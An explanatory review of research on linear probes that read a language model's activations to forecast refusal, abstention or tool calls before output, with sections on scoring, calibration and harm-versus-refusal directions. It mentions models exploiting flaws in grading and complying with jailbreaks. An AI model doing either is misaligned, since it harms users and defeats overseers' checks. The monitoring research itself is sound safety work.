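# Reading a language model's upcoming actions from its activations before it produces output

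## What is read from the model, when, and how a forecast is scored

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes in a prompt, computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The intermediate results of this computation are lists of numbers called activations, which anyone who runs a model on their own machines can save. Some researchers take activations from a point before the model acts and train a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate whether the model will, for example, refuse a request, call an outside tool or exploit a flaw in how its work is graded.

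An operator could use such a forecast to stop a run before the model writes a harmful answer or deletes a file, and Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, built early-warning systems on that idea. Other researchers care more about what a successful forecast implies for the reasoning text that many models now write before they answer. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, ask whether a model reasons before or after it settles on an action. For both purposes, it matters how far ahead the forecasts reach and whether they stay accurate in a new setting. Published numbers on both points are hard to compare unless one knows which activation the researchers read, what they trained the probe to predict and how they scored it.

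### The vectors inside a transformer

The models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, for each of them. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there, a step that Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write in roughly this form:

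h(layer l, token t) = h(layer l−1, token t) + Attention(l, t) + MLP(l, t)

The running sum h is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer takes in what earlier layers have added to the stream, then adds its own output. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Most probes take their input from the residual stream.

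The model computes a vector at every layer for every token of the prompt, but it produces its first word of output from only the top vector at the last token. GPT-J-6B, the model that Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied in *Future Lens*, has 28 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a 500-token prompt yields 14,000 vectors, or about 57 million numbers, before the model produces any output.

Attention uses only the current token and earlier ones, so a token's vector doesn't depend on anything after it. Within the prompt, only the last token's vector can therefore reflect the entire prompt. This property also makes the experiments easier to run. A researcher can let the model finish, run the complete text through it once more, and save the vectors at any position, because later text doesn't affect them. Esakkiraja and colleagues collected their activations this way.

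### Early in depth and early in time

"Early" can mean either a low layer in the model or a time before the output. An activation from the top layer at the last prompt token is early only in the second sense.

Ashok and May varied both the layer and the token position they probed. Probes on the lowest layers forecast poorly, and whether middle or high layers worked better depended on the dataset. For their main experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, they used layer 18 of 32. To test token position, they trained probes on every token of the question in a reading-comprehension dataset, all of which the model processes before producing any output. Tokens from the first quarter of the question gave near-random forecasts. Forecasts improved steadily at later tokens, with a clear jump at the last few.

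Only time counts towards the lead, meaning the distance between the reading and the action it forecasts. Depending on the setting, researchers measure it in tokens, sentences, tool calls or rounds of interaction. Four moments of reading recur:

- The last-prompt reading, at the final token of the input, when the model has written nothing. Esakkiraja and colleagues label this position "pre_gen".
- A reading within the reasoning, some fraction of the way through the chain of thought (the text a model writes before its answer or action).
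- A reading at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer or the tool call begins.
- A reading one or more steps ahead, for agents that act many times in a row: the researcher reads at one call or round and forecasts the action at a later one.

Even a reading at the end of the prompt needs a precisely defined position, because chat models wrap the user's words in a fixed template that adds a few formatting tokens after the instruction. When Zhao and colleagues removed these tokens, the refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 100 to 85.3 percent for Llama-2-chat-7B, from 98 to 81.3 percent for Qwen2-Instruct-7B, and from 96 to 58.9 percent for Llama-3-Instruct-8B. The formatting tokens carry no information about the request, but a good part of the computation behind a refusal seems to happen there. A probe on the last word of the instruction and a probe on the last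 token of the template are therefore different measurements, even if papers describe both as reading "the end of the prompt".

Readings at the end of the reasoning can mislead in a different way, because the model may already have written down its decision. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can act or abstain, places probes at 25, 50 and 75 percent of the reasoning and at its end. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes at the first three positions scored between 0.64 and 0.68, statistically no better than a forecaster that had only the text, which scored 0.631. The probe at the end scored 0.976. *Why2Speak* takes this as a sign that the decision forms late, but warns that an activation from the end of the reasoning may contain information copied from the explanation the model has just written. If the last sentence of the reasoning states that the model will abstain,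 a probe at that point may be detecting little more than that statement, which a person could read in the transcript.

### From a vector to a forecast

Nearly all the studies use linear probes. The probe multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

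Suppose an activation has just two numbers, h = (0.9, 0.4), and the probe has weights w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. The weighted sum is 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.4 = 1.4, adding b gives 0.9, and sigmoid(0.9) is about 0.71. If the probe is trained to predict refusal, this score is an estimated 71 percent probability that the model will refuse. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of weights. To find w and b, the researcher collects cases with known outcomes and uses an optimiser to adjust both until the scores are near 1 for cases where the action happened and near 0 for the rest. Ashok and May often needed fewer than a thousand training cases.

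A simpler method needs no optimiser. It subtracts the average activation of the cases in which the model complied from the average of those in which it refused, giving the difference-of-means direction. If the refusals average (0.8, 0.3) and the compliances (0.2, 0.5), the direction is (0.6, −0.2). Multiplying the toy activation by this direction gives 0.54 − 0.08 = 0.46. The midpoint between the two averages gives 0.22, so the new case lies on the refusal side. This direction ignores how the numbers vary together within each group, which a fitted probe can use, but it is easy to compute. A researcher can also add it to the model's activations to test whether the behaviour changes, which is called steering. Esakkiraja and colleagues use a fitted probe for the forecasts and the difference of means for steering.

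The choice of which probe to report can make a result look better than it is. Esakkiraja and colleagues trained a separate probe at each of nine positions in every fourth layer, and they plot both the best layer and the average over layers. With that many probes, the best score will be partly luck if the researcher selects the probe on the same cases used to compute the reported score. *Why2Speak* guards against this with nested selection, which chooses the layer using different cases from those in the final test.

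### What AUROC measures

The most common metric is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose a probe that predicts refusal gives two refusals scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two compliances scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The refusal scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, all except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 0.75.

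AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no cut-off, and imbalanced data do not inflate it. If a model refuses 90 percent of the prompts in a test, a forecaster that always predicts refusal is 90 percent accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5.

AUROC does not depend on how rare bad actions are, which is a drawback when the probe is used as an alarm. A probe with a respectable AUROC might, at a given cut-off, catch 90 percent of bad runs and flag 10 percent of harmless ones. If one run in a thousand is bad, then in 10,000 runs the alarm catches 9 of the 10 bad ones and also goes off in 999 harmless ones. Readers cannot see this problem in a study that reports AUROC without the false-alarm rate.

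Ashok and May measure accuracy only on forecasts whose confidence passes a threshold. A calibration step sets the threshold so that about 90 percent of those forecasts should be right. On one set of answerable and unanswerable questions, their probes were over 90 percent accurate at forecasting whether the model would abstain, but that figure covers only the little over 15 percent of questions on which they gave a forecast.

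A forecast's score means little under any metric unless it is compared with a text baseline, which is a forecaster that gets the same information as text but sees no activations. For example, someone who reads a request for bomb-making instructions can predict a refusal from the text alone.

### What the label makes of the probe

A probe learns to predict the labels it is trained on. If those labels mark prompts as harmful or harmless, it learns to detect a kind of input. To forecast behaviour, it needs labels that record what the model did when it was run on each case.

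Whether a request is harmful and whether the model will refuse it are easy to confuse, because in ordinary data the two almost coincide. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Llama-2 refused every harmful request in the standard set. If those requests are combined with harmless ones that the model answers, the labels "harmful" and "refused" match in every case, so even a perfect score can't show which of them the probe has picked up. Distinguishing them requires harmful requests that the model answers or harmless ones that it refuses.

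Zhao and colleagues collected harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They computed one average activation for refused harmful requests and another for accepted harmless requests, then checked which average the misbehaving cases were closer to. Accepted harmful requests were closer to the harmful average at the last token of the instruction, but closer to the accepted average at the last token of the template, a few positions later. The pattern held in all three models, although in Llama-2 it appeared at the template position only in the later layers. Activations thus group mainly by the kind of request at the end of the instruction and mainly by the model's upcoming behaviour at the end of the template.

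The When2Call benchmark includes an answer key that marks, for each query, whether a model should call a tool. Esakkiraja and colleagues took their probe labels from what the model actually did in the recorded run instead of from the key. Had they used the key, their probe would have forecast the correct action, which differs from the model's action whenever the model errs.

Some labels depend on facts outside the model. Ashok and May's probes could predict better than chance which option a model would choose in a multiple-choice test, but they were near chance at predicting whether that choice would be wrong. Ashok and May argue that a linear probe can only use what the activations already encode, and that a model without the relevant knowledge doesn't encode which of its answers are wrong.

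How a study decides that a behaviour took place also matters. Zhao and colleagues, following common practice, count a response as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". A probe with that label forecasts the phrase, which usually coincides with a refusal, but a model that apologises and then helps anyway would also count as refusing.

### The ceiling that random sampling sets

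Models usually draw each token at random according to its probability, so two runs on the same prompt can diverge at the first token and end in different actions. The model computes the activations at the last prompt token before the first draw, so they are the same in both runs, and a probe that reads them gives both runs the same forecast.

Some errors are therefore unavoidable. If a model complies in 7 of 10 runs of one prompt and refuses in 3, a forecaster that always predicts compliance is right 70 percent of the time, and no forecast from that prompt can do better. If the model complies with probability p, the best possible accuracy on that prompt is the larger of p and 1 − p, and the ceiling for a whole test is the average of these values over its prompts. A test in which half the prompts always end the same way and half split 70 to 30 has a ceiling of 85 percent.

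AUROC has a ceiling too. Suppose there is a second prompt on which the model complies in only 2 of 10 runs, and the forecaster's scores are the true probabilities, 0.7 and 0.2. The 20 runs contain 9 compliances and 11 refusals, which make 99 pairs. The scores order 56 pairs correctly and 6 wrongly, and tie on 37. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.75, even though no forecaster could know more in advance.

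A probe that scores 0.75 may therefore be mediocre or nearly perfect, and the only way to tell is to run each prompt many times. Some studies of forecasts made during the reasoning have measured how often outcomes are mixed. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) distinguishes properties of a single run from properties of the distribution over reruns. If the target is the probability of compliance, a forecast of 0.7 for the first prompt is exactly right. However, estimating that probability takes dozens to hundreds of fresh runs per input, which in this work are needed only once, to label the training data.

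The ceiling on a forecast's score rises as the model writes. Each sampled token becomes part of the text that later activations depend on, so by the end of the reasoning most of the random draws that affect the outcome have already happened. This partly explains why later readings score better, but they also give less advance warning. Switching random sampling off removes the ceiling in principle, because the outcome is then a fixed function of the prompt. But a single weighted sum of activations would still have to predict the result of a computation that the model spreads over hundreds of steps, and I would not expect it to do that in general.

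### Why the activations might contain anything about later output

Research on planning gives some reason to think that a vector at the end of the prompt can carry information about a language model's later actions, at least over short distances. It is not obvious that the vector should carry information about an action hundreds of tokens away, because training rewards the model for predicting the next token.

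Pal and colleagues tried to recover the tokens that GPT-J-6B would write after the next one, up to three positions further on, from single activation vectors. Their most successful method inserted the vector into the model's run on an unrelated prompt, which they had optimised for this purpose, and let the remaining layers process it. At best, this recovered later tokens with over 48 percent accuracy, against 20.1 percent for a baseline that guesses each token from the one before. Accuracy for these later tokens peaked in the middle layers, whereas accuracy for the immediate next token peaked at the last layer. Linear readers did much worse, scoring below 30 percent at the middle layer for every type of token. The test used only positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly, which probably made the task easier.

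Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, detected planned words further in advance in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They decomposed its activations on rhyming couplets into features, which are recurring patterns that a researcher can interpret. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. When the team injected features for a different word in 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70 percent of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the model had not planned a word in the others or their tools had missed the plan.

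It is unclear how common this is. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to produce that word and to write a context in which the word fits. The paper's simplest test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the unwritten word "accountant". Among the Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the smallest always chose "a", and only the largest reliably produced "an" where it belonged. Switching off the "accountant" features hurt performance on the "an" cases. In couplets, changing the rhyme features changed the rhyme in the larger models, but the words before it fitted the new rhyme no better than the original words had.

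Hanna and Ameisen also object to treating a successful probe as evidence of a plan. A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to forecast many tokens ahead, even though no planning is involved. Probes can also decode information that the model never uses. Ma and Rui found what looks like an example in *Where's the Plan?* (2026). A linear probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three model families they tested, but swapping activations between runs showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. This need not be a defect in a forecast, since a probe can predict an action from any signal that reliably accompanies it. But the forecast may fail if the setting changes and that signal no longer accompanies the action.

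## Forecasting refusal and compliance from the prompt alone

An operator would like to know, before the first word appears, whether a model will refuse a dangerous request or help with it. Ashok and May tested such forecasts with the last-prompt reading, the activation at the final token of the input. The first version of their paper, from February 2025, describes the method and reports most of the measurements. The later NeurIPS version adds a result on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. No reading of the prompt can reflect anything that enters the context later, such as a search result or the user's next message.

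### How the probe gets its labels

Ashok and May let Llama-3.1-8B respond to each prompt in full and saved the output of layer 18 at the last prompt token. They checked each response for the behaviour of interest and trained a linear probe to predict the result from the saved activation. They chose behaviours that are easy to recognise in the text, such as which option the model picks or whether it refuses, so nobody had to label responses by hand.

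One example asks whether osteoclasts, a type of bone cell, deposit bone or resorb it. The model's response opens by describing osteoclasts as cells that break down bone tissue, and names option B only at the end. A reader could guess the answer from that opening, but the probe has to forecast it from the activations at the colon that ends the prompt.

Two of the refusal datasets, SelfAware and KnownUnknown, mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Their prompts included worked examples of reasoning about the question first and then either answering or declining, so a forecast from the prompt has to predict a choice that the model states only after its whole explanation. The third dataset, WildJailbreak, contains plainly harmful requests, disguised harmful requests and benign ones. Its prompt instructed the model to comply unless the request was malicious.

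Because of that instruction, the model was in effect classifying requests as malicious or benign, then refusing or complying accordingly. A probe that detected this classification would also forecast the refusal. It's unclear how much the result would carry over to a model that refuses because of its safety training, with no such instruction in the prompt.

### A threshold that lets the probe defer

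An ordinary probe makes a forecast for every prompt, even when it is close to guessing. Ashok and May point out that if the model's explanation has any influence on its final answer, the prompt alone can't always determine the outcome. They therefore let the probe defer, in which case the model runs as usual.

The decision depends on the probe's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the outcome it favours. If it puts the chance of refusal at 0.3, it favours compliance with a confidence of 0.7. The threshold comes from a validation set, a group of cases with known outcomes that played no part in training:

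1. Pick a candidate threshold q and keep only the validation cases on which the probe's confidence is at least q.
2. Compute the share of these cases in which the forecast was right.
3. Repeat for other values of q, and choose the lowest one for which the share is at least 90 percent.
4. On a new prompt, give a forecast if the confidence is at least q, and defer otherwise. If no value of q reaches 90 percent, always defer.

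Suppose there are twelve validation cases. The forecasts are correct for the nine with the highest confidence, from 0.98 to 0.70, wrong for the next two, at 0.66 and 0.60, and correct for the last, at 0.55. A threshold of 0.66 keeps ten cases, nine of them correct, which is exactly 90 percent. Lowering it to 0.60 gives nine out of eleven, or 82 percent, and 0.55 gives ten out of twelve, or 83 percent. The threshold is therefore 0.66. A new prompt with a confidence of 0.80 gets a forecast, and one with 0.62 doesn't.

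Ashok and May describe this as conformal prediction, a family of calibration methods with a mathematical guarantee. The standard version gives every possible outcome a misfit score, here one minus the probability that the probe assigns to it. Suppose the misfit of the true outcome is computed for each of 99 validation cases. If a new case comes from the same source, the misfit of its true outcome is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so there is a 90 percent chance that it is no higher than the 90th smallest validation score. The method lists every outcome whose misfit is at or below that cut-off, so the list contains the true outcome at least 90 percent of the time. If the cut-off is below 0.5, at most one outcome can qualify, and an empty list amounts to deferring.

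The argument holds only if the validation cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of seeing them. Independent draws from a single source meet this condition. It fails when someone keeps rewriting a request until it gets past a filter, or when the prompts go to a new version of the model, whose activations and behaviour may both have changed.

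The threshold in the four steps controls accuracy among the forecasts that the probe gives, which the standard guarantee doesn't cover. That guarantee counts an empty list as a miss, because the list doesn't contain the true outcome. A probe that gives a forecast on 15 percent of cases can therefore be right on at most 15 percent of all cases, so a 90 percent guarantee of this kind cannot apply to it. With a large validation set, accuracy among the given forecasts should roughly hold for new prompts from the same source. But this is an ordinary statistical expectation, not the proven bound that the first version claims, and it is slightly optimistic because the method picks the lowest threshold that passes.

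### Coverage, accuracy and the jailbreak result

The first version of Ashok and May gives these results for refusal and for errors of format:

| Behaviour to forecast | Data | Cases with a forecast | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining an unanswerable question | KnownUnknown | over 15% | over 90% |
| Declining an unanswerable question | SelfAware | 44% | over 90% |
| Refusing a malicious request | WildJailbreak | 83% | over 90% |
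| Breaking a required data format (JSON) | three question-answering sets | over 8% on two sets, none on the third | at least 84% |

Coverage was even lower when Ashok and May tried to forecast whether the model would be confident in its answer. In one version of this test, they dropped the middle half of the cases, and the probes still typically produced a forecast for only about 4 percent of the remaining cases.

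The accuracy figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often each outcome occurs, since always predicting a common enough outcome would pass the 90 percent threshold. The threshold also applies to accuracy over both outcomes combined, so it can hide poor accuracy on the rarer one. The first version compares its probes with chance but not with a text baseline, so it does not show whether the activations predict the outcome better than the words of the request do.

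In the later version of their paper, Ashok and May report that an early-warning system using the probes reduced jailbreaking by 91 percent. An unofficial summary of the paper puts the rates on WildJailbreak at 30 percent without the system and 2.7 percent with it. This would be a large practical gain, but it is weak evidence that the probe forecasts the model's behaviour. A system could eliminate jailbreaking by blocking every request, or every harmful request, without forecasting the model's response. Ruling out these alternatives requires the false-alarm rate and the probe's forecasts for harmful requests that the model would have refused anyway.

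Ashok and May also used the probes to save computation on 27 text-classification datasets, where the model normally writes an explanation before it names a category. When the probe's confidence was high enough, they skipped the explanation and returned the probe's forecast as the answer. This cut the computation used for generation by 65 percent on average. Accuracy rose by 0.46 points on average, and the worst loss was 1.34 points.

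Those accuracy figures measure how often the returned answers were correct, not how often they matched what the model would have answered. Accuracy can therefore fall only slightly even when a fair number of forecasts are wrong. The wrong forecasts tended to be on questions that the model was likely to get wrong anyway, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. Some forecasts didn't match the model's answer but were the correct answer to the question.

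### Unseen datasets, output length and model size

To test the probes on unfamiliar data, Ashok and May trained and calibrated them on all but one dataset at a time, then tested them on the one left out. They did this for multiple-choice questions and for sentiment, where the model judges whether a text is positive. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, the probes reduced computation by 68 percent and accuracy by 0.4 points. On average across all the held-out datasets, they reduced computation by 81 percent and accuracy by 2.3 points.

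The probe saved more computation on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, which is not an entirely good sign. It saves computation only when it gives a forecast, so it apparently deferred less often on the unfamiliar datasets, and its forecasts did more damage there. A threshold too lenient for the new data would produce this pattern, and nothing in the method prevents that once the cases are no longer exchangeable. The comparison is rough because the 65 percent figure covers all five tasks and the 81 percent figure covers only two. In the first version, this test included no refusal datasets, so it doesn't show whether a refusal probe works on a new kind of request.

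Probes on earlier tokens of the prompt forecast poorly, yet their predictions were slightly more confident than those of probes on later tokens. This is a problem for a system that uses confidence to decide when to defer.

Ashok and May report that forecasts get slightly worse as the output gets longer. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.061 with output length and practically zero with prompt length. Questions that call for long explanations may also be harder, so the first correlation does not isolate the effect of forecasting further ahead. Among Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, probes did consistently better on the larger models. The main results also held for a Mistral model and a DeepSeek reasoning model.

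### Recognising harm is enough to score well

A probe trained on refusals may learn only to recognise harmful requests, and it could still forecast most outcomes correctly. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of 500 harmful prompts and 3 percent of 500 harmless ones. A perfect detector of harmful requests, with no information about the model, would forecast the outcome correctly in 475 + 485 = 960 cases, or 96 percent. It would be wrong about the 25 harmful requests the model answers and the 15 harmless ones it refuses, and these unexpected cases are where an operator most needs a forecast.

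Harmful prompts are easy to detect from their activations. Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, separated harmful prompts from others with up to 99 percent accuracy before the model had generated anything. The features they used were still present when the model went on to comply. A filter using these features can therefore catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, but a forecast of refusal based on them would be wrong in those cases. Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*, also read activations just before generation, to estimate how likely a prompt is to be a jailbreak.

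Even filters make errors when trained only on clear-cut cases. *Before the Last Token* examines probes that read only the final token of a prompt in three instruction-tuned models. The probes were trained on plainly harmful and plainly benign prompts. They caught most plainly harmful requests, but missed many jailbreaks and raised false alarms on harmless prompts that touched on safety. Some of the evidence they missed was present at earlier tokens of the user's message. A high score on clear-cut prompts is therefore a poor guide to performance on unusual ones, whether the probe predicts harmfulness or the model's behaviour.

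### Harmful requests that the model accepts

Testing whether activations carry information about refusal beyond harm requires comparing equally harmful requests, some that the model refuses and some that it complies with. Zhao and colleagues come closest to this comparison. They found that activations group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by refusal or compliance at the end of the template.

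They also gave each request a score for harm and a score for refusal. Both use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With h for the activation at the end of the template, the refusal score is the average over all layers of

similarity(h, average of refused requests) − similarity(h, average of accepted requests)

The harm score is computed the same way at the last token of the instruction, using the averages for harmful and harmless requests. In Llama-2, the two scores rose and fell together for ordinary requests. But harmless requests that the model refused had clearly negative harm scores, and many harmful requests that it accepted had positive ones.

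*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) computed a refusal direction as the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions at the last token. Zhao and colleagues recount that removing this direction from a model stopped it from refusing, and adding it made the model refuse even benign requests. Because the two groups of instructions differed both in harmfulness and in whether the model refused, the method could not show which of these the direction represented. Many later papers took it to represent harm.

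Zhao and colleagues computed two directions, one for harm at the last instruction token and one for refusal at the end of the template. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged only about 0.1. Steering with either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, at the best layer for each direction, the harm direction caused refusals 94 percent of the time and the refusal direction 100 percent. The harm direction was much less effective in the other two models.

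Since both directions can lead to a refusal, that experiment can't show whether they do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. For harmless requests, adding the harm direction changed the usual "No" to "Certainly", as expected if it makes the model rate the request as more harmful. Adding the refusal direction left the "No" in place, as expected if it only pushes the model towards declining. For harmful requests, subtracting the harm direction led to "No", whereas subtracting the refusal direction did not. This is fairly strong evidence for two separate signals, at least in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

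Zhao and colleagues' result is weaker evidence that a probe can forecast refusal among equally harmful requests. The models refused nearly every request in two of the harmful datasets, so the researchers used another collection, Sorry-Bench, to get enough harmful requests that the models accepted. Models often comply with requests in some of Sorry-Bench's categories, and its requests may simply be milder or worded differently. The harmless requests that the models refused came from XSTest, which deliberately uses alarming words in innocent questions, such as how to "strangle" financial options. These differences in wording could explain some of the grouping by refusal at the end of the template. The same requests group by harm a few tokens earlier, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. A direct test would take refused and accepted requests from the same source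 and report an AUROC for individual prompts within each level of harm.

### Where a harm signal gives the wrong forecast

Zhao and colleagues turned the harm score into a filter called Latent Guard. It correctly classified 93.9 percent of the harmful requests that Llama-2 had accepted, 59.3 percent for Llama-3 and 54.6 percent for Qwen2. For harmless requests that the models had refused, the figures were 100, 78.5 and 91.6 percent. As forecasts of refusal, all of these correct classifications would be wrong, because the models had accepted the harmful requests and refused the harmless ones.

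Jailbreak methods differ in how they affect the two signals. Persuasive rewording sometimes turned the harm score negative, as if the request were harmless. The other methods that Zhao and colleagues examined generally lowered the refusal score, but in some cases the harm score stayed high. For those prompts, a probe that reads harm would wrongly forecast refusal, while a probe that reads the refusal signal might correctly forecast compliance. Pooling results across several kinds of jailbreak can hide this difference.

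Harm scores also hardly changed when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, even though the models began to accept harmful requests that were not among the examples. This makes the harm signal useful for a filter, but a forecast that depends on it would keep predicting refusals after the model had stopped refusing. Zhao and colleagues saw similar results for the refusal representation, so reading at the end of the template may not solve the problem either. A probe's labels would need to come from the fine-tuned model's own behaviour.

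In Qwen2, the harm direction also varied with the kind of request. The direction for hateful and violent content had an average similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories. The refusal directions were much more alike, with an average similarity of 0.89. A probe for refusal might therefore work better on new types of harmful request than a probe for harm, although Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

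### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

A model can also decline because it doesn't know the answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared such refusals with confident wrong answers. Both are failures to give the correct answer, so the comparison holds that failure fixed and varies whether the model declines or answers anyway. Kazei turned off random sampling, so sampling doesn't limit how accurate the forecast can be.

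Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 of 784 factual questions correctly, declined 147 and gave wrong answers to 402. On the questions it declined or got wrong, always predicting a wrong answer would be right 73.2 percent of the time. The best probe at the last prompt token reached an AUROC of 0.944. The more informative comparison is with four text baselines, which used features such as the question's words, length and subject area. The probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the strongest baseline.

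A text baseline is especially important here because all 147 refusals were to questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all such questions name a year. When Kazei compared refusals only with wrong answers to other questions about that period, so that the date was little help in predicting refusals, the probe's advantage over this baseline grew to 9.6 points. In Gemma 2 2B, the overall advantage was 16.3 points. These margins are the clearest evidence among these studies that activations contain information about an upcoming refusal that can't be found from the text alone.

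In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe's advantage was only 2.2 points, which is within the variation between test splits. Llama declined 475 of the 487 questions about recent events that it didn't answer correctly, so the date in the question is enough to predict most of its refusals. On two other question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, a refusal probe on the same model beat the strongest text baseline by 18.4 and 25.4 points. Kazei also warns that an advantage of a couple of points can arise by chance, because the probe's score is the best of 29, one per layer, while the baseline's is the best of only four.

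The probe seems to detect mainly the first word of Qwen's refusals, so whether it forecasts refusal as such is less clear. These refusals almost always open with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the probe worked best at the deepest layer, where the model is about to choose its first token. When Kazei passed the probe's direction through the step that turns activations into token scores, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as".

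Steering results suggested the same thing. Kazei pushed the activation towards refusal on questions that Qwen had answered wrongly. At a strength of 0.9 times the activation's usual length, 97 percent of the responses began with a typical refusal opening, but only 30 percent were refusals. The rest still gave an answer. Forcing the response to start with such an opening, without changing the activations, also led to a refusal about a third of the time. Pushing the activation away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers largely intact.

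If a refusal starts with the first word, a probe that reads the last prompt token may predict it only one token ahead, even if the response is long. Ashok and May's unanswerable questions are a harder test because the model writes its reasoning before it declines. The probe deferred on more than half of these questions in SelfAware and most of them in KnownUnknown.

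## Forecasting tool calls and action sequences before the model reasons

The refusals that Kazei studied usually began with the first word of the response, but reasoning models allow a harder test because they write a chain of thought before they act. Esakkiraja and colleagues saved activations from before that reasoning began and used a probe to forecast whether it would end in a tool call, a structured output that makes outside software do something such as run a search or look up the weather. The forecasts were very accurate, and the researchers took this as evidence that models can choose an action before they reason. But in many of these tasks, the request and the list of tools make the right action obvious, so the probe may be picking up what the task calls for rather than a decision the model has made.

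### Probes before, during and after the reasoning

In the main benchmark, When2Call, each case contains a user's request and a list of tool definitions, which may be empty. The test set has 3,652 multiple-choice cases and 300 cases in which another language model grades the response. The right response is a tool call in about 57 percent of cases, a direct answer in 12 percent, a request for missing information in 14 percent and a statement that the tools can't help in 17 percent.

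Esakkiraja and colleagues built a second test from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Its "Simple" cases contain requests that a listed tool can handle, and its "Irrelevance" cases contain requests that no listed tool fits.

They ran two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on both benchmarks and recorded whether each response ended in a tool call. They probed nine positions: the last prompt token, the start and end of the reasoning, several points between 5 and 75 percent of the way through it, and the first token after it. They tested each probe on cases excluded from its training data.

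At the last prompt token, the AUROC was above 0.90 for all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 for three. The best probes were in the middle and later layers. In the cases the researchers set aside for steering, the models' normal reasoning after the prompt averaged between about 160 and 1,060 tokens, depending on the model, the benchmark and the group of cases.

About 5 percent of the way into the reasoning, the scores dropped, and by the end they had recovered to nearly 1. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty, but there may be a simpler explanation. The last prompt token is the same formatting token in every case, so its activation differs between cases only because of the text before it. A token 5 percent of the way into the reasoning could be almost any word, which adds variation unrelated to the tool call. The prompt is still in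 the model's context at that point, so the dip doesn't mean the model has lost the information.

The action forecast at the last prompt token matched the one read at the end of the reasoning in over 80 percent of cases, and the late reading matched the model's behaviour almost perfectly. If the early and late readings each favoured a tool call in 57 percent of cases but were otherwise unrelated, they would still agree 51 percent of the time by chance. In the appendix, the scores for a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, show the same dip and recovery at medium and high reasoning effort, but its early readings agreed with the final ones less often than in the two main models.

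### What the prompt already settles

Some tool calls are easy to forecast from the prompt alone. If a user asks about the weather and the only tool is a weather function, almost any competent model will call it. An accurate early forecast shows that the activations encode something about the prompt that determines the outcome, but that may only be how well the tool fits the request.

In several examples from Esakkiraja and colleagues' paper, a person could have made the same forecast from the prompt. When a user asked for the weather in Quintana Roo and the model had a weather function, the probe gave a tool call a probability of 1.00. When a user asked for an application's name and version and none of the tools could provide them, the probability was below one in a hundred million. When a user asked the model to play "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control, it was 0.16.

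Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report a text baseline, so it is unclear how much better the probe is than one. The gap could be small. Suppose the benchmark's answer key marks a tool call as correct in 95 percent of the cases where the model makes one and as incorrect in 95 percent of the cases where it doesn't. A forecaster that used only the key would then have an AUROC of 0.95. A useful check would be to look only at cases where the model departs from the key, and see whether the probe predicts the model's choice or the key's answer.

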